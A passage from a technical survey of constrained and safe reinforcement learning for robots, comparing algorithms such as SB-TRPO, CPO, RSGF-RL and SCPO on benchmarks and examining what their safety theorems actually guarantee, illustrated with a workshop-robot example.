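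Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealised update converges to the lowest achievable cost when there are finitely many states and actions. For any β below 1, it also converges to the highest reward among policies with that cost. For the practical blend, they prove only that small enough steps lower the cost, and that these steps don't lower the reward if the cost step doesn't work against it. The second proof assumes exact gradients, which a robot learning from samples doesn't have.

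### Seven tasks with a cost limit of zero

The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other model-free algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Five are navigation tasks at the hardest level: Push and Goal, each with both the Point and Car robots, and Circle, in which Car drives round a circle without leaving a marked area. The other two are Velocity tasks, which set speed limits for a simulated hopper and a simulated swimmer. The ten other algorithms all had a cost limit of zero. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps from five random starting points, and SB-TRPO used β = 0.75 throughout.

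Average reward and average cost are poor measures of strict safety, so Wagner and colleagues also report the safety probability and the *safe reward*, which is the average return when every unsafe episode counts as zero. A robot that earns 10 points on every delivery but violates the limit on half of them has a safe reward of 5.

The table lists safe reward, then safety probability, for SB-TRPO and four of its competitors. TRPO-Lagrangian combines an adjustable penalty for constraint violations with a trust region. FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO with a simpler method. P3O is based on PPO and steadily raises its penalty up to a fixed maximum.

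| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 11 / 0.81 | 8.1 / 0.96 | 7.1 / 0.94 |
| Point Push | 0.33 / 0.79 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −0.49 / 0.78 | −0.2 / 0.66 | 0.23 / 0.78 |
| Car Push | 0.38 / 0.71 | −1.3 / 0.93 | −0.19 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.72 | 0.29 / 0.76 |
| Point Goal | 1.6 / 0.68 | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.09 / 0.79 | 2.2 / 0.34 | −0.02 / 0.64 |
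| Car Goal | 1.4 / 0.66 | −0.73 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.75 | 1.6 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.52 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 / 1.0 | 880 / 1.0 | 72 / 0.6 | 970 / 1.0 | 110 / 0.98 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 / 0.98 | −3.8 / 0.99 | 1.3 / 0.33 | 15 / 0.88 | 94 / 0.88 |

The trade-off is clearest in Point Goal. CPO completes 86% of episodes without a violation, but its reward is negative, so the robot tends to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO is safe in 68% of episodes and makes some progress on the task. FOCOPS is safe in only 34%, yet it collects so much reward in those episodes that its safe reward is still the highest of the three. No method beats another on both measures, so the choice depends on how much a violation matters. None of them is safe enough for a robot working among people. SB-TRPO's average cost on this task is 18, which would satisfy the usual benchmark limit of 25 even though almost a third of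 its episodes are unsafe.

In the Car Circle row, by contrast, CPO and SB-TRPO are equally safe, but SB-TRPO gets almost eight times the reward, so safety can't explain CPO's low reward. Videos show the CPO robot moving back and forth near the centre instead of driving round the circle. Wagner and colleagues also found that CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction of increasing reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that the algorithm spent much of its training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly within 60 to 70 degrees of that direction.

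Safe reward counts an unsafe episode as zero, which is more than a safe episode with a return of −1.5. This matters for the negative entries, because a policy that does badly at the task can raise its safe reward by violating constraints more often. The measure works well only for policies that earn positive returns.

The comparison also favours SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues tuned β on these tasks but ran the competing methods with a software library's default settings, changing only the cost limit. Even so, SB-TRPO isn't the best method on every task. FOCOPS matches its safety on Hopper Velocity with a higher reward, and P3O gets about twice its reward on Swimmer Velocity, though with violations in 12% of episodes, compared with 2% for SB-TRPO.

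### Loosening the limit

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the competitors with a cost limit of 15 on four of the tasks. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, and the other three also ended below 0.01. The cost limit allows a policy to break the speed limit on 15 steps in every episode, and these policies broke it in almost every episode, so their safe reward was close to zero.

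They conclude that a looser limit can greatly reduce safety without a matching gain in reward. This fits Swimmer Velocity, but the navigation results are more mixed. On Car Circle, loosening the limit raised the safe reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, from 0.54 to 11 but lowered its safety probability from 0.97 to 0.69. On Point Goal, it raised the safe reward of RCPO, a Lagrangian method, from about zero to 1.0, with a safety probability of 0.71. SB-TRPO scored 1.6 and 0.68 there, and the two methods' results overlap given the variation between training runs. So part of SB-TRPO's advantage on the harder tasks comes from setting the other methods' cost limit to zero, where they perform badly. A designer who wants zero violations might still get a better policy from some of them by setting a positive limit, but would have to tune it for each task.

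### The frontier

A *Pareto frontier* is the set of results that no other available result beats on both safety and reward. When Wagner and colleagues varied the safety bias β between 0.6 and 0.9, SB-TRPO's results traced a nearly straight line, with a higher β giving a higher safety probability and a lower reward. Most competing methods fell below this line or had negative reward. The slope of the line is the amount of reward lost for each gain in safety probability, like the 2.1 points in the workshop. Because the line is nearly straight, this amount stays about the same along the whole range.

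This frontier depends on the algorithm as much as on the task. According to the convergence theorem, every β below 1 should eventually lead to the same cost and the same reward. In the experiments, different values of β gave different results, so the frontier must partly reflect limited training, noisy estimates and the approximations in the practical algorithm. When Wagner and colleagues trained SB-TRPO for more than twice as long on a button-pressing task, both safety and reward kept improving, which supports this explanation.

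Small design choices can also change the results substantially. The version of SB-TRPO in the table works directly from the returns of recorded episodes. A version with a learned critic and the same β = 0.75 had a safe reward of 5.0 and a safety probability of 0.51 on Point Goal, better than FOCOPS on both measures. Raising β to 0.8 in that version reduced the safe reward to 1.7 and increased the safety probability to 0.69. Wagner and colleagues consider SB-TRPO fairly insensitive to β, but given these results, β seems to need careful tuning.

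No algorithm in the comparison came close to a safety probability of 1 on the Push and Goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect causes that all the methods share. For example, the robot incurs a cost in these tasks only when it touches something it should avoid, so the algorithm learns nothing from a near miss. They recommend adding safeguards when the robot is deployed.

### When is the loss real?

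Some of the lost reward is unavoidable, because if the fastest behaviour is unsafe, every safe policy must be slower. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy without constraints on each task, using an algorithm called TD3. The table compares this policy's return and share of unsafe steps with those of USL.

| Task | No constraint | USL |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 1,382 / 95% | 966 / 0.6% |
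| Quadrotor following a circular path | 249 / 48% | 242 / 0.2% |
| Point robot among hazards | 13.7 / 5.4% | 6.4 / 1.5% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past another cube | 0.16 / 13% | 0.96 / 0.2% |

The four-legged robot loses 30% of its return, and most of this is probably a real loss in task performance, since its reward comes from running fast. The quadrotor loses only 3% of its return and becomes almost perfectly safe. The arm's constrained policy is both safer and much more successful, so it involves no trade-off.

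The Point robot loses more than half its return with USL, but a Lagrangian method on the same task reduced unsafe steps from 5.4% to 2.5% while losing about 1.4 points, for a return of 12.3. USL reduced unsafe steps further, to 1.5%, but its return was another 5.9 points lower. Removing the last violations may reduce return the most. But these results come from two different algorithms, so USL may also be a poor optimiser on this task.

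A better algorithm can recover some of the task performance lost to safety constraints. SHAPO, a modified way of updating the policy, improved the trade-off between return and violations for a PID Lagrangian method at every initial penalty weight tested. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods on Safety Gymnasium after one million steps. Its two algorithms, which reuse old data, achieved substantially higher return than methods that don't, with similar or fewer violations. CPO was typically conservative early on and gained reward slowly. After so little training, part of the performance that seems lost to safety is due to slow learning.

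A constraint can also act when it isn't needed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in ATACOM, a safety layer between a learned policy and the motors. ATACOM works with model-free learners, but it needs the robot's equations of motion and, in its basic form, a formula for each constraint. Near a boundary, it shrinks the part of an action perpendicular to the boundary, whether the robot is moving toward it or away, and leaves movement along it unchanged. A robot close to a wall therefore has as much difficulty moving away from it as moving closer.

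Magliano and colleagues' fix, ATACOM-DC, calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each boundary and switches off the constraints whose boundaries the robot wouldn't approach. If the model and the constraints are exact, the safety guarantee stays the same, because only actions that were already safe are treated differently. They tested the change on simulated air hockey, with a Kuka industrial arm and a simpler planar arm, and on a quadrotor that follows a target around an obstacle. Over 15 random seeds per experiment, the robots learned faster and generally did better at the task than with the original method. Violations were mostly lower or similar, except early in training. The faster Kuka arm had some small violations, which they attributed to parts of the real control system missing from the model.

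In these experiments, an unconstrained learner performed better at the end on the quadrotor task and one version of planar air hockey by continuing to break the constraints. On the Kuka task, the unconstrained learner failed to learn at all, so the safety layer made success possible.

Physical robots show the same mixture. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, had a Kuka arm pick fruit while avoiding a moving obstacle. Their method, ACS, trains a policy with a Lagrangian penalty and then corrects any action that a learned critic considers too risky. They ran each method for 50 episodes:

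| Method | Success rate | Average number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 86% | 3.6 |
| ACS | 62% | 0.24 |
| USL | 56% | 0.88 |
| CSC (conservative safety critics) | 42% | 1.74 |

ACS gives up 24 points of success relative to PPO but avoids more than 90% of the collisions. USL and CSC succeed less often than ACS and collide more. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes comparing methods by the ratio of safety gained to reward lost. With PPO as the baseline and success in place of reward, ACS avoids 0.14 collisions for each point of success it gives up, USL 0.09 and CSC 0.04. A policy with a high ratio may still not be safe enough, because a method that prevented only one collision in a hundred would also score well if it barely reduced success.

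Tolerating less risk doesn't always reduce reward. In a simulated reaching task, Chen, Zhao and colleagues varied how much risk ACS tolerates. Lowering the level from 1 to 0.2 cut the cost rate from 0.05 to 0.003 and improved the average return from −222 to −138. Lowering it further to 0.05 worsened the return to −196 and hardly changed the cost rate. On the physical arm, ACS and USL differed in success by only three episodes out of 50, which is too few to rank the two methods on success.

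## Why can safety during learning not be guaranteed without prior knowledge?

The algorithms compared so far learn which actions are dangerous partly by taking them, so they violate the safety limit during training even when the final policy is cautious. A better algorithm could reduce these violations, but no algorithm can guarantee avoiding them from the first step and still learn the task well unless it starts with some knowledge of what is safe.

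### Two possible floors

Suppose builders lay a new resin floor in a corridor that a workshop robot has never used. The corridor would shorten each delivery by 20 seconds. The resin might grip as well as the old concrete, or it might be so slick that the robot can't brake and slides into people at the far end. The robot has only driven on concrete, so its records fit both possibilities equally well.

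The robot's choices depend only on those records and its own random numbers. Its records are the same in both worlds until it first enters the corridor, so the probability that it ever enters is also the same. If the designer guarantees an accident probability of at most 1% in the slick world, the robot can enter with probability at most 1% in either world. In the world with good grip, it therefore has at least a 99% chance of never discovering the shortcut. Over 1,000 deliveries, it wastes on average at least 0.99 × 20 × 1,000 = 19,800 seconds, or five and a half hours.

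A larger network or more training on concrete can't help, because neither provides any information about resin. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the same point about any agent that can learn only by trying actions, because an untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". The argument doesn't apply if the robot has another source of information, such as the manufacturer's friction figure for the resin.

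### What the theorems prove

The formal versions measure performance by *regret*, the total amount a learner loses compared with the best safe behaviour. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (*sublinear* regret), but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to that number.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, use the two worlds in a short proof. In each of T rounds, an agent either acts or abstains for a reward of zero. Every situation is T units away from the familiar one. Acting always earns 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad world, where L limits how fast rewards can worsen as situations become less familiar. With L = 1 and 1,000 rounds, acting even once loses 999 in the bad world, and never acting forgoes 1,000 in the good one. If each world is equally likely, the expected regret is about 500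 or more whatever the agent does. The proof makes the harsh assumption that longer runs involve less familiar situations, but Liaw and Plaut use it to show that caution alone isn't always enough.

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, describe more generally when a learner gets stuck. Their learner must choose a safe action in every round, with high probability. It starts with a set of actions that it knows to be safe and a list of possible safety rules, one of which is true. Suppose there is a larger set P* with three properties:

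1. Every action in P* is safe.
2. Even exact measurements of every action in P* leave each action outside it unsafe under at least one rule that still fits the data.
3. The best action in P* is worse than the best safe action by at least c*.

The learner can then never leave P*, and its regret over T rounds is at least T × c*. In the workshop, P* is the set of routes over concrete and c* is 20 seconds per delivery.

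In the simplest example, zero is the only action known to be safe, and the unknown rule multiplies the action by hidden numbers. Action zero always gives a result of zero, so taking it provides no information about those numbers. Similarly, if standing still is the only action known to be safe, a robot learns nothing about the floor's grip by doing it.

Sridharan and Yoo also prove that a condition of this kind is necessary in the long run, though only for a simplified problem where the loss is fixed and each unsafe action performs exactly as well as the best safe one. The impossibility applies to robot learning in general, even though a robot's actions affect its later states and their rounds are separate choices, because a robot task can consist of one-step episodes. Most of the difficulty disappears if the learner only has to keep the *sum* of its constraint values growing more slowly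 than T, because it can then try uncertain actions and learn from the violations.

### A known safe policy

The standard remedy in constrained decision problems is to give the learner a policy that it knows is strictly within the limit. *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, any algorithm that with high probability respects a cost threshold in every round has regret proportional to the number of rounds. Sublinear regret is possible if the learner knows one strategy strictly below the threshold. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) makes the same assumption and explains that the first rounds are the most critical because the learner knows nothing about its environment yet.

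*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) shows how prior knowledge affects safety guarantees in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions. If the learner knows a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost, the paper's algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. If such a policy exists but the learner has to find it, the total excess cost stays below a constant however long learning continues. If the learner knows only that some policy meets the limit, possibly with no margin, the total excess cost can keep growing, but more slowly than the number of episodes.

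The algorithm for the first case chooses at random between the known policy and a more ambitious one. Suppose the workshop's cost limit is 25 and the known policy averages 5 unsafe steps per delivery. An untried policy could be unsafe on all 1,000 steps. If the robot uses it with probability p, the expected cost stays within the limit when

1,000p + 5(1 − p) ≤ 25, so p ≤ 2%

If the known policy averaged 24 unsafe steps instead, p could be at most about 0.1%, and the robot would explore about 20 times less often. Stradi and colleagues prove that regret must depend on the gap between the known policy's average and the limit.

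Because the limit applies only to expected cost, the robot may stay too close to someone throughout the 2% of deliveries when it explores. The method also can't work with a cost limit of zero, because that leaves no margin for exploration.

### How much must a controller know at the start?

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study one of the simplest control problems. A position x changes at each step according to

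next x = a·x + b·u + noise

where u is the controller's action and a and b are unknown. The controller must keep the expected next position, a·x + b·u, within fixed limits. Schiffer and Janson state that, with no information about a and b, no first action is guaranteed to be safe. Strictly, their system starts at x = 0, where doing nothing is safe for one step. But noise then moves it away, and from any other position every action is unsafe for some values of a and b.

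A rough range for each number can be enough. Suppose the workshop robot must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre of an aisle and is now 0.4 metres to the right. If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.5 and 1.5, the action u = −0.2 brings the expected position to between 0.06 and 0.34 metres right of the centre. The action is safe for every pair of values in these ranges, and observing its result helps narrow them.

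Schiffer and Janson assume such a range and a known controller that stays slightly inside the limits. Their algorithm then learns with sublinear regret and stays safe with a probability that approaches 1 as the run gets longer. They observe that safe learning is clearly impossible if no safe controller can be identified. As far as they know, no one has determined exactly how much prior information is required, even for this one-dimensional problem.

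### What each assumption makes possible

The 2023 survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides methods for safety during training into those that need a lot of prior knowledge about the environment and those that need less but explore more conservatively. The main kinds of prior knowledge differ in what they allow and in how easily a robot team can check them.

| Assumption | What it makes possible | Can a team check it? |
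|---|---|---|
| A safe starting policy | The robot has something safe to do from the first step | Partly. Years of operation on the same floor are good evidence, but testing a new policy on the robot is already risky |
| Smooth dynamics, with a known maximum rate of change | Results from one action limit what a similar action can do | Measurements can disprove the rate but never confirm it everywhere |
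| A recovery action that works from every state | The robot can try something and withdraw before harm occurs | Yes on familiar floors, with braking tests, but not on the untested one |
| Disturbances with a known maximum size | A fixed margin can cover every possible disturbance | Often for motors, from their specifications, but hardly for people |

Smoothness lets a robot extend its knowledge gradually. Suppose it stops within 30 centimetres from a speed of 0.5 metres per second, and engineers know that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 15 centimetres to its stopping distance. At 0.6 metres per second it will stop within 45 centimetres, so it can safely try that speed with half a metre of clear floor ahead. If it stops in 36 centimetres, it can next try 0.69 metres per second. This works for speed on concrete, but the robot can't use it to predict its stopping distance on the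 resin, because grip may change abruptly where the two floors meet.

A recovery action has the same weakness in the corridor. The robot's emergency brake is reliable on concrete, but it may not work on resin. Some methods make even stronger assumptions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes one earlier algorithm that relies on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state, and another that needs someone to reset the system manually at every step.

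The robot could also ask a person before entering the corridor. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that can ask for help either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the person's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation works nearly as well in similar ones, both the rate of questions and the agent's extra risk compared with the person's can approach zero. This is perhaps the easiest assumption for a robot team to arrange, though the person must know whether the resin is safe.

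### Training in simulation

Training in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, still requires prior knowledge, because someone has to choose the friction of the simulated resin, and the real friction is unknown. Engineers can vary the friction between runs, but they must then assume that the real value lies within the range they chose. Wendl and colleagues express this assumption as a known maximum difference between the simulator and the real dynamics. Safety on the first real run then depends on how well the policy transfers, and the two-worlds argument applies again if both possible floors are consistent with the simulator.

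### Zero violations from almost no data?

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, appear to contradict the argument, since their algorithm promises zero violations using only the most recent instant of data. They describe the robot's motion as

rate of change of the state = f(x) + g(x)·u

where f, the drift, is completely unknown and g describes how actions affect the state. They first prove that observing the present state alone isn't enough. Whatever action the controller chooses at the edge of the safe region, some drift would push the system out.

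But under their assumptions, any recent history is enough, however short. In one of their simulations, the system must stay between −0.2 and 0.2. It starts at 0.1999, moving outwards at a speed of about 0.1 with an action of about −0.2. Subtracting the action from the speed gives a drift of about 0.3, so the controller needs an action below −0.3 to turn the system back. It can correct the action in time because the drift changes continuously, so its value a moment ago is close to its current value.

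The theorem therefore replaces knowledge of the drift with other knowledge:

- The controller knows in which directions its actions push the state, and how strongly to within known factors.
- It can push the state in every direction independently.
- It has a known, smooth formula for the distance to danger.
- It measures and acts continuously, without noise.
- It can act as strongly as necessary.

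The slick corridor violates several of these conditions. The wheels may have almost no effect there, which would make the assumed minimum strength wrong. The motors also can't supply unlimited force. Even on concrete, two wheels can't push the robot sideways. The paper's own vehicle simulation has four state variables and one steering control, so it doesn't meet the condition about independent directions. It also limits the steering and updates it only every 0.02 seconds. The vehicle stayed safe throughout training, but the theorem doesn't explain why. Ray, Nakahira and Kar leave noise and discrete time steps to future work.

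### Model-based learners face the same limit

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that an algorithm can't guarantee hard safety at every training step without prior knowledge of the dynamics. For model-free learning, it aims to limit expected violations instead. Model-based methods avoid this problem if engineers supply a correct model, as they do for many safety filters. If the robot must learn the model from its own data, the problem remains, because the model fits both floors equally well until the robot has driven on the resin.

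Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, show that even a learner that only aims to build a model needs prior knowledge to stay safe. The learner begins with a set of possible dynamics and may start a trial only where the system would stay safe under every member of the set that fits the data so far. If the initial set is unrestricted, no trial meets this condition. Otherwise, each result rules out some members, which can make new starting points safe. If the dynamics are linear and noise-free with n state variables, the algorithm either learns them exactly from at most n one-step trials or proves that safe learning is impossible with the prior knowledge it was given.

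Model-free learners can also be safe during training if they have the right prior knowledge. Wagener and colleagues' guarantee, described earlier, can apply to an ordinary model-free algorithm, but it depends on a backup policy that is safe from the start.

A learned model has the advantage of being able to estimate its uncertainty about untried actions. SOOPER, the model-based algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if a known safe policy takes over after the next action. If the total would reach the limit, the safe policy takes over immediately. For example, if a workshop robot has a limit of 25 unsafe steps and has already taken 10, then, ignoring discounting, it could continue with an estimate of 12 but not with an estimate of 16.

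The proof that SOOPER keeps expected cost within the limit requires the safe policy, known smoothness constants, a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, Gaussian noise and reliable uncertainty estimates. A team could test the safe policy and the noise to some extent, but the bound on complexity would be very hard to justify. Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from a policy trained in simulation and ran it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the starting policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning.

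## What do the theorems behind constrained policy updates prove?

A model-free learner without prior knowledge can't be sure of staying safe, but several model-free algorithms come with theorems about constraint violations during training. Both can be true because the theorems mostly bound averages and assume a good deal about what the learner can measure. With typical training settings, some of the bounds are also so high that no policy could exceed them.

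### How far one CPO update can overshoot

CPO searches a small trust region for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that after each such update,

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here J_C is the expected discounted cost, d is the cost limit, and δ is the largest average KL divergence that the trust region permits, not a failure probability. To define ε, suppose the robot takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. ε is the largest change, up or down, that this can make to the expected cost from any state.

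The second term, the permitted excess, arises because CPO estimates the new policy's cost in the states that the old policy visited. If an update makes the workshop robot brake slightly later, the robot will meet people at closer range, where it has little data. With δ = 0.01, an update can move an average of up to √(δ/2), or about 7%, of the probability from some actions to others. The factor 1 − γ is squared because the robot drifts further from the old states as the episode continues, and the cost of being in the new states also adds up.

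Mestres and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 when they ran CPO on a simulated humanoid. With these values and ε = 1, the permitted excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

But if the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the theorem doesn't rule out a robot that is unsafe at every step. Even ε = 0.01 gives an excess of 14. By comparison, the usual benchmark limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5 if they are evenly spread.

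To reduce the excess to 1 with ε = 1, the designer would need a δ about two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit if the first policy meets it. That update penalises every change to the policy, and when γ is close to 1, the penalty makes the steps too small to be practical. CPO replaces this penalty with a trust region, which allows larger steps but loses the exact guarantee.

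The bound is still useful for design. Dividing δ by four halves the permitted excess, and a small enough change in the action probabilities can't make the expected cost jump. A small change in a neural network's weights, by contrast, can alter behaviour completely, which is a good reason to measure updates by their effect on actions. The excess doesn't accumulate over training, because the bound for each update is measured from d. However, the theorem covers only updates that find a policy within the estimated limit, not recovery steps.

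The theorem also assumes that the effect of each action on future cost is known. For the untested resin floor, this would mean knowing how dangerous it is before the robot has driven on it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, acknowledge that their bounds, like CPO's, leave out the error of estimating such quantities from rollouts. To compensate for errors, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In simulation, this almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors, but they don't prove how large the margin needs to be.

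### A bound for the whole of training

RSGF-RL (reinforcement learning based on the "robust safe gradient flow"), the algorithm of Mestres and colleagues, has a theorem that includes estimation error and covers many updates. Let V be the expected cost minus the limit, so that a policy meets the limit when V ≤ 0. At each update, the algorithm first calculates the change in the network's parameters that would best increase the reward. It then finds the closest change ξ that satisfies

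αV + g·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where g is the gradient of the expected cost, and α and β are positive constants that the designer chooses. Finally, it moves the parameters by hξ, where h is the step size.

This condition restricts the update more as the policy gets closer to the limit. For example, take a policy with a single parameter, where raising the parameter by 1 adds 1 to the expected cost. If α = 0.5, β = 1 and the reward alone favours ξ = 2, the algorithm makes these choices:

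| Expected cost | Permitted ξ | Chosen ξ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | −2.73 to 0.73 | 0.73 |
| At the limit | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 above the limit | −1.71 to −0.29 | −0.29 |

If the cost is more than 1 above the limit, no ξ satisfies the condition, and the algorithm takes a step that only lowers the cost. With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays there throughout training.

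A real learner has only estimates. For this case, Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, after t updates

V ≤ Πₜ·V₀ + (1 − Πₜ)·c̄

V₀ is the starting value of V. Πₜ starts at 1, and each update multiplies it by 1 − αh. If the first policy meets the limit, the excess never rises above c̄. If it doesn't, its initial excess shrinks over time, eventually to at most about c̄. The value of c̄ depends on the errors in the estimates:

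c̄ = ζ + e + (√n·ζ′ + e)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here n is the number of parameters, e is the tolerance for random error, and L limits how quickly the cost gradient changes. The bias, or systematic error, is ζ in the estimated cost and ζ′ in each component of its gradient. More rollouts reduce the random error but not the biases. Even a small ζ′ matters because it is multiplied by √n, so with 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 per component becomes about 0.3. PPO and learned critics both introduce bias, and Mestres and colleagues have no tight estimate of how much.

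### Fifty billion rollouts per update

For a large network, the theorem requires at least

N ≥ 2nB² ln(4n/q) / e²

independent rollouts for every update, where B is the largest possible size of each component of a rollout's gradient estimate and q is the permitted probability of failure per update. Suppose n = 100,000, B = 1 and e = 0.01, and the designer wants 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. The failure probabilities add up, so q must be 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. Then

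N ≥ 2 × 100,000 × ln(4 × 10¹⁰) / 0.0001 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁰

This is about 49 billion rollouts per update. Almost all of them are needed for the gradient, since estimating the expected cost alone would take about 260,000.

When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to squat, each update used 24 steps, or about half a second of movement, from each of 4,096 simulated robots. The whole training run had about 590 million steps, equivalent to 1.2 million full episodes. Their network was also larger than the one in the example, with more than 160,000 weights. The cost estimates covered only 24 of an episode's 500 steps, which is another source of bias.

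The theorem would be weak at these settings even with enough rollouts. For squatting, α was 0.00002 and h was 0.5, so Πₜ falls only from 1 to 0.94 over roughly 6,000 updates. A policy that started above the limit could therefore still exceed it by 94% of the initial amount at the end of training without contradicting the theorem. The small α also increases c̄. With no bias and e = 0.01, the last term of c̄ is at least 2.5, while the experiment's limit allows a discounted cost of only about 0.02. Mestres and colleagues suggest tightening the limit by c̄ if a designer needs to satisfy it exactly, but here that would require a negative number of unsafe steps.

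### A humanoid and a drone

In practice, RSGF-RL first calculates an ordinary PPO update and keeps that update if it satisfies the condition on ξ. Otherwise, it replaces the update with the closest one that does.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The tasks had different safety limits:

- **Walking:** the humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.67 metres high and nearly upright, with its centre of pressure inside the area that its feet support.
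- **Squatting:** its body had to stay at least 0.4 metres high.
- **Crawling:** its body and head had to stay below a ceiling, which came down from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training.
- **Flying:** the drone had to reach a new target every five seconds while staying at least 10 centimetres from obstacles and the edge of the arena. Some of the obstacles moved towards it.

The experiments used five random seeds and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer unsafe episodes than PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting and crawling, RSGF-RL kept to the height limits, unlike PPO. For the drone, PPO's reward included added safety penalties, but PPO still had more violations than RSGF-RL, along with a higher return. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

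Only the squatting experiment had a wider comparison. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with a very similar reward. But PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight. A fixed penalty has no such theorem, so the theorem probably doesn't explain the good results. RSGF-RL's practical advantage is that the designer doesn't have to search for this weight, which depends heavily on the task. RSGF-RL has its own settings, though. Mestres and colleagues report that these needed little tuning for the drone, but the α they used there was 5,000 times the one for the humanoid.

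The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials or failures, so we can't estimate a violation rate from these results.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on rollouts and step sizes, and that the theorem doesn't directly cover the moving ceiling in the crawling task.

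### Limiting the worst step

A limit on total cost can allow one severe violation if the other steps are safe. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* presents an algorithm, SCPO, that instead limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in an episode. Standard algorithms work with sums, so SCPO turns this maximum into a sum. It records the highest cost so far and, when a step exceeds it, adds the difference. If the workshop robot comes 10, 5 and then 20 centimetres too close to someone, SCPO adds 10, 0 and 10, for a total of 20, which is the worst intrusion.

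If the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the highest cost in an episode is 1 whenever any violation occurs. The average of this maximum across episodes is the probability that an episode contains a violation, so SCPO's limit on it is a chance constraint. When costs vary in size, a limit on the average still permits rare, severe violations. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations can still happen in deployment.

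The theorem states that each update meets the limit w with no excess. SCPO achieves this by including the worst-case error in the constraint:

estimated highest cost + 2(H + 1)·ε·√(δ/2) ≤ w

where the episode runs from step 0 to step H. For 1,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 141. If costs are at most 1, no useful limit leaves room for that. The experiments set the limit to zero, so only a policy with no expected violations at all could satisfy the constraint. Until training finds one, the algorithm has to use recovery steps or accept updates that merely lower the estimated cost, and the theorem covers neither.

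SCPO reached an average episode cost near zero on several simulated tasks where CPO and Lagrangian methods did not. On one navigation task, the estimated bound was only about 0.001 above the true value, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, although the two overlapped early in training because of approximation errors. The bound can therefore be much tighter in practice than in the worst case, but an ε estimated from visited states may miss the most dangerous ones.

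In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for most episodes rather than for their average. They limit the mean of each episode's highest cost plus k times its variance. At least a fraction 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1) of episodes then stays within the limit, where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy produces. If ψ = 0.01, k = 100 gives 99%, but k = 10 gives only 50%. The method doesn't require a model of the dynamics, but a designer who doesn't know ψ can't tell what probability a given k guarantees.

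### Limiting the probability of a costly episode

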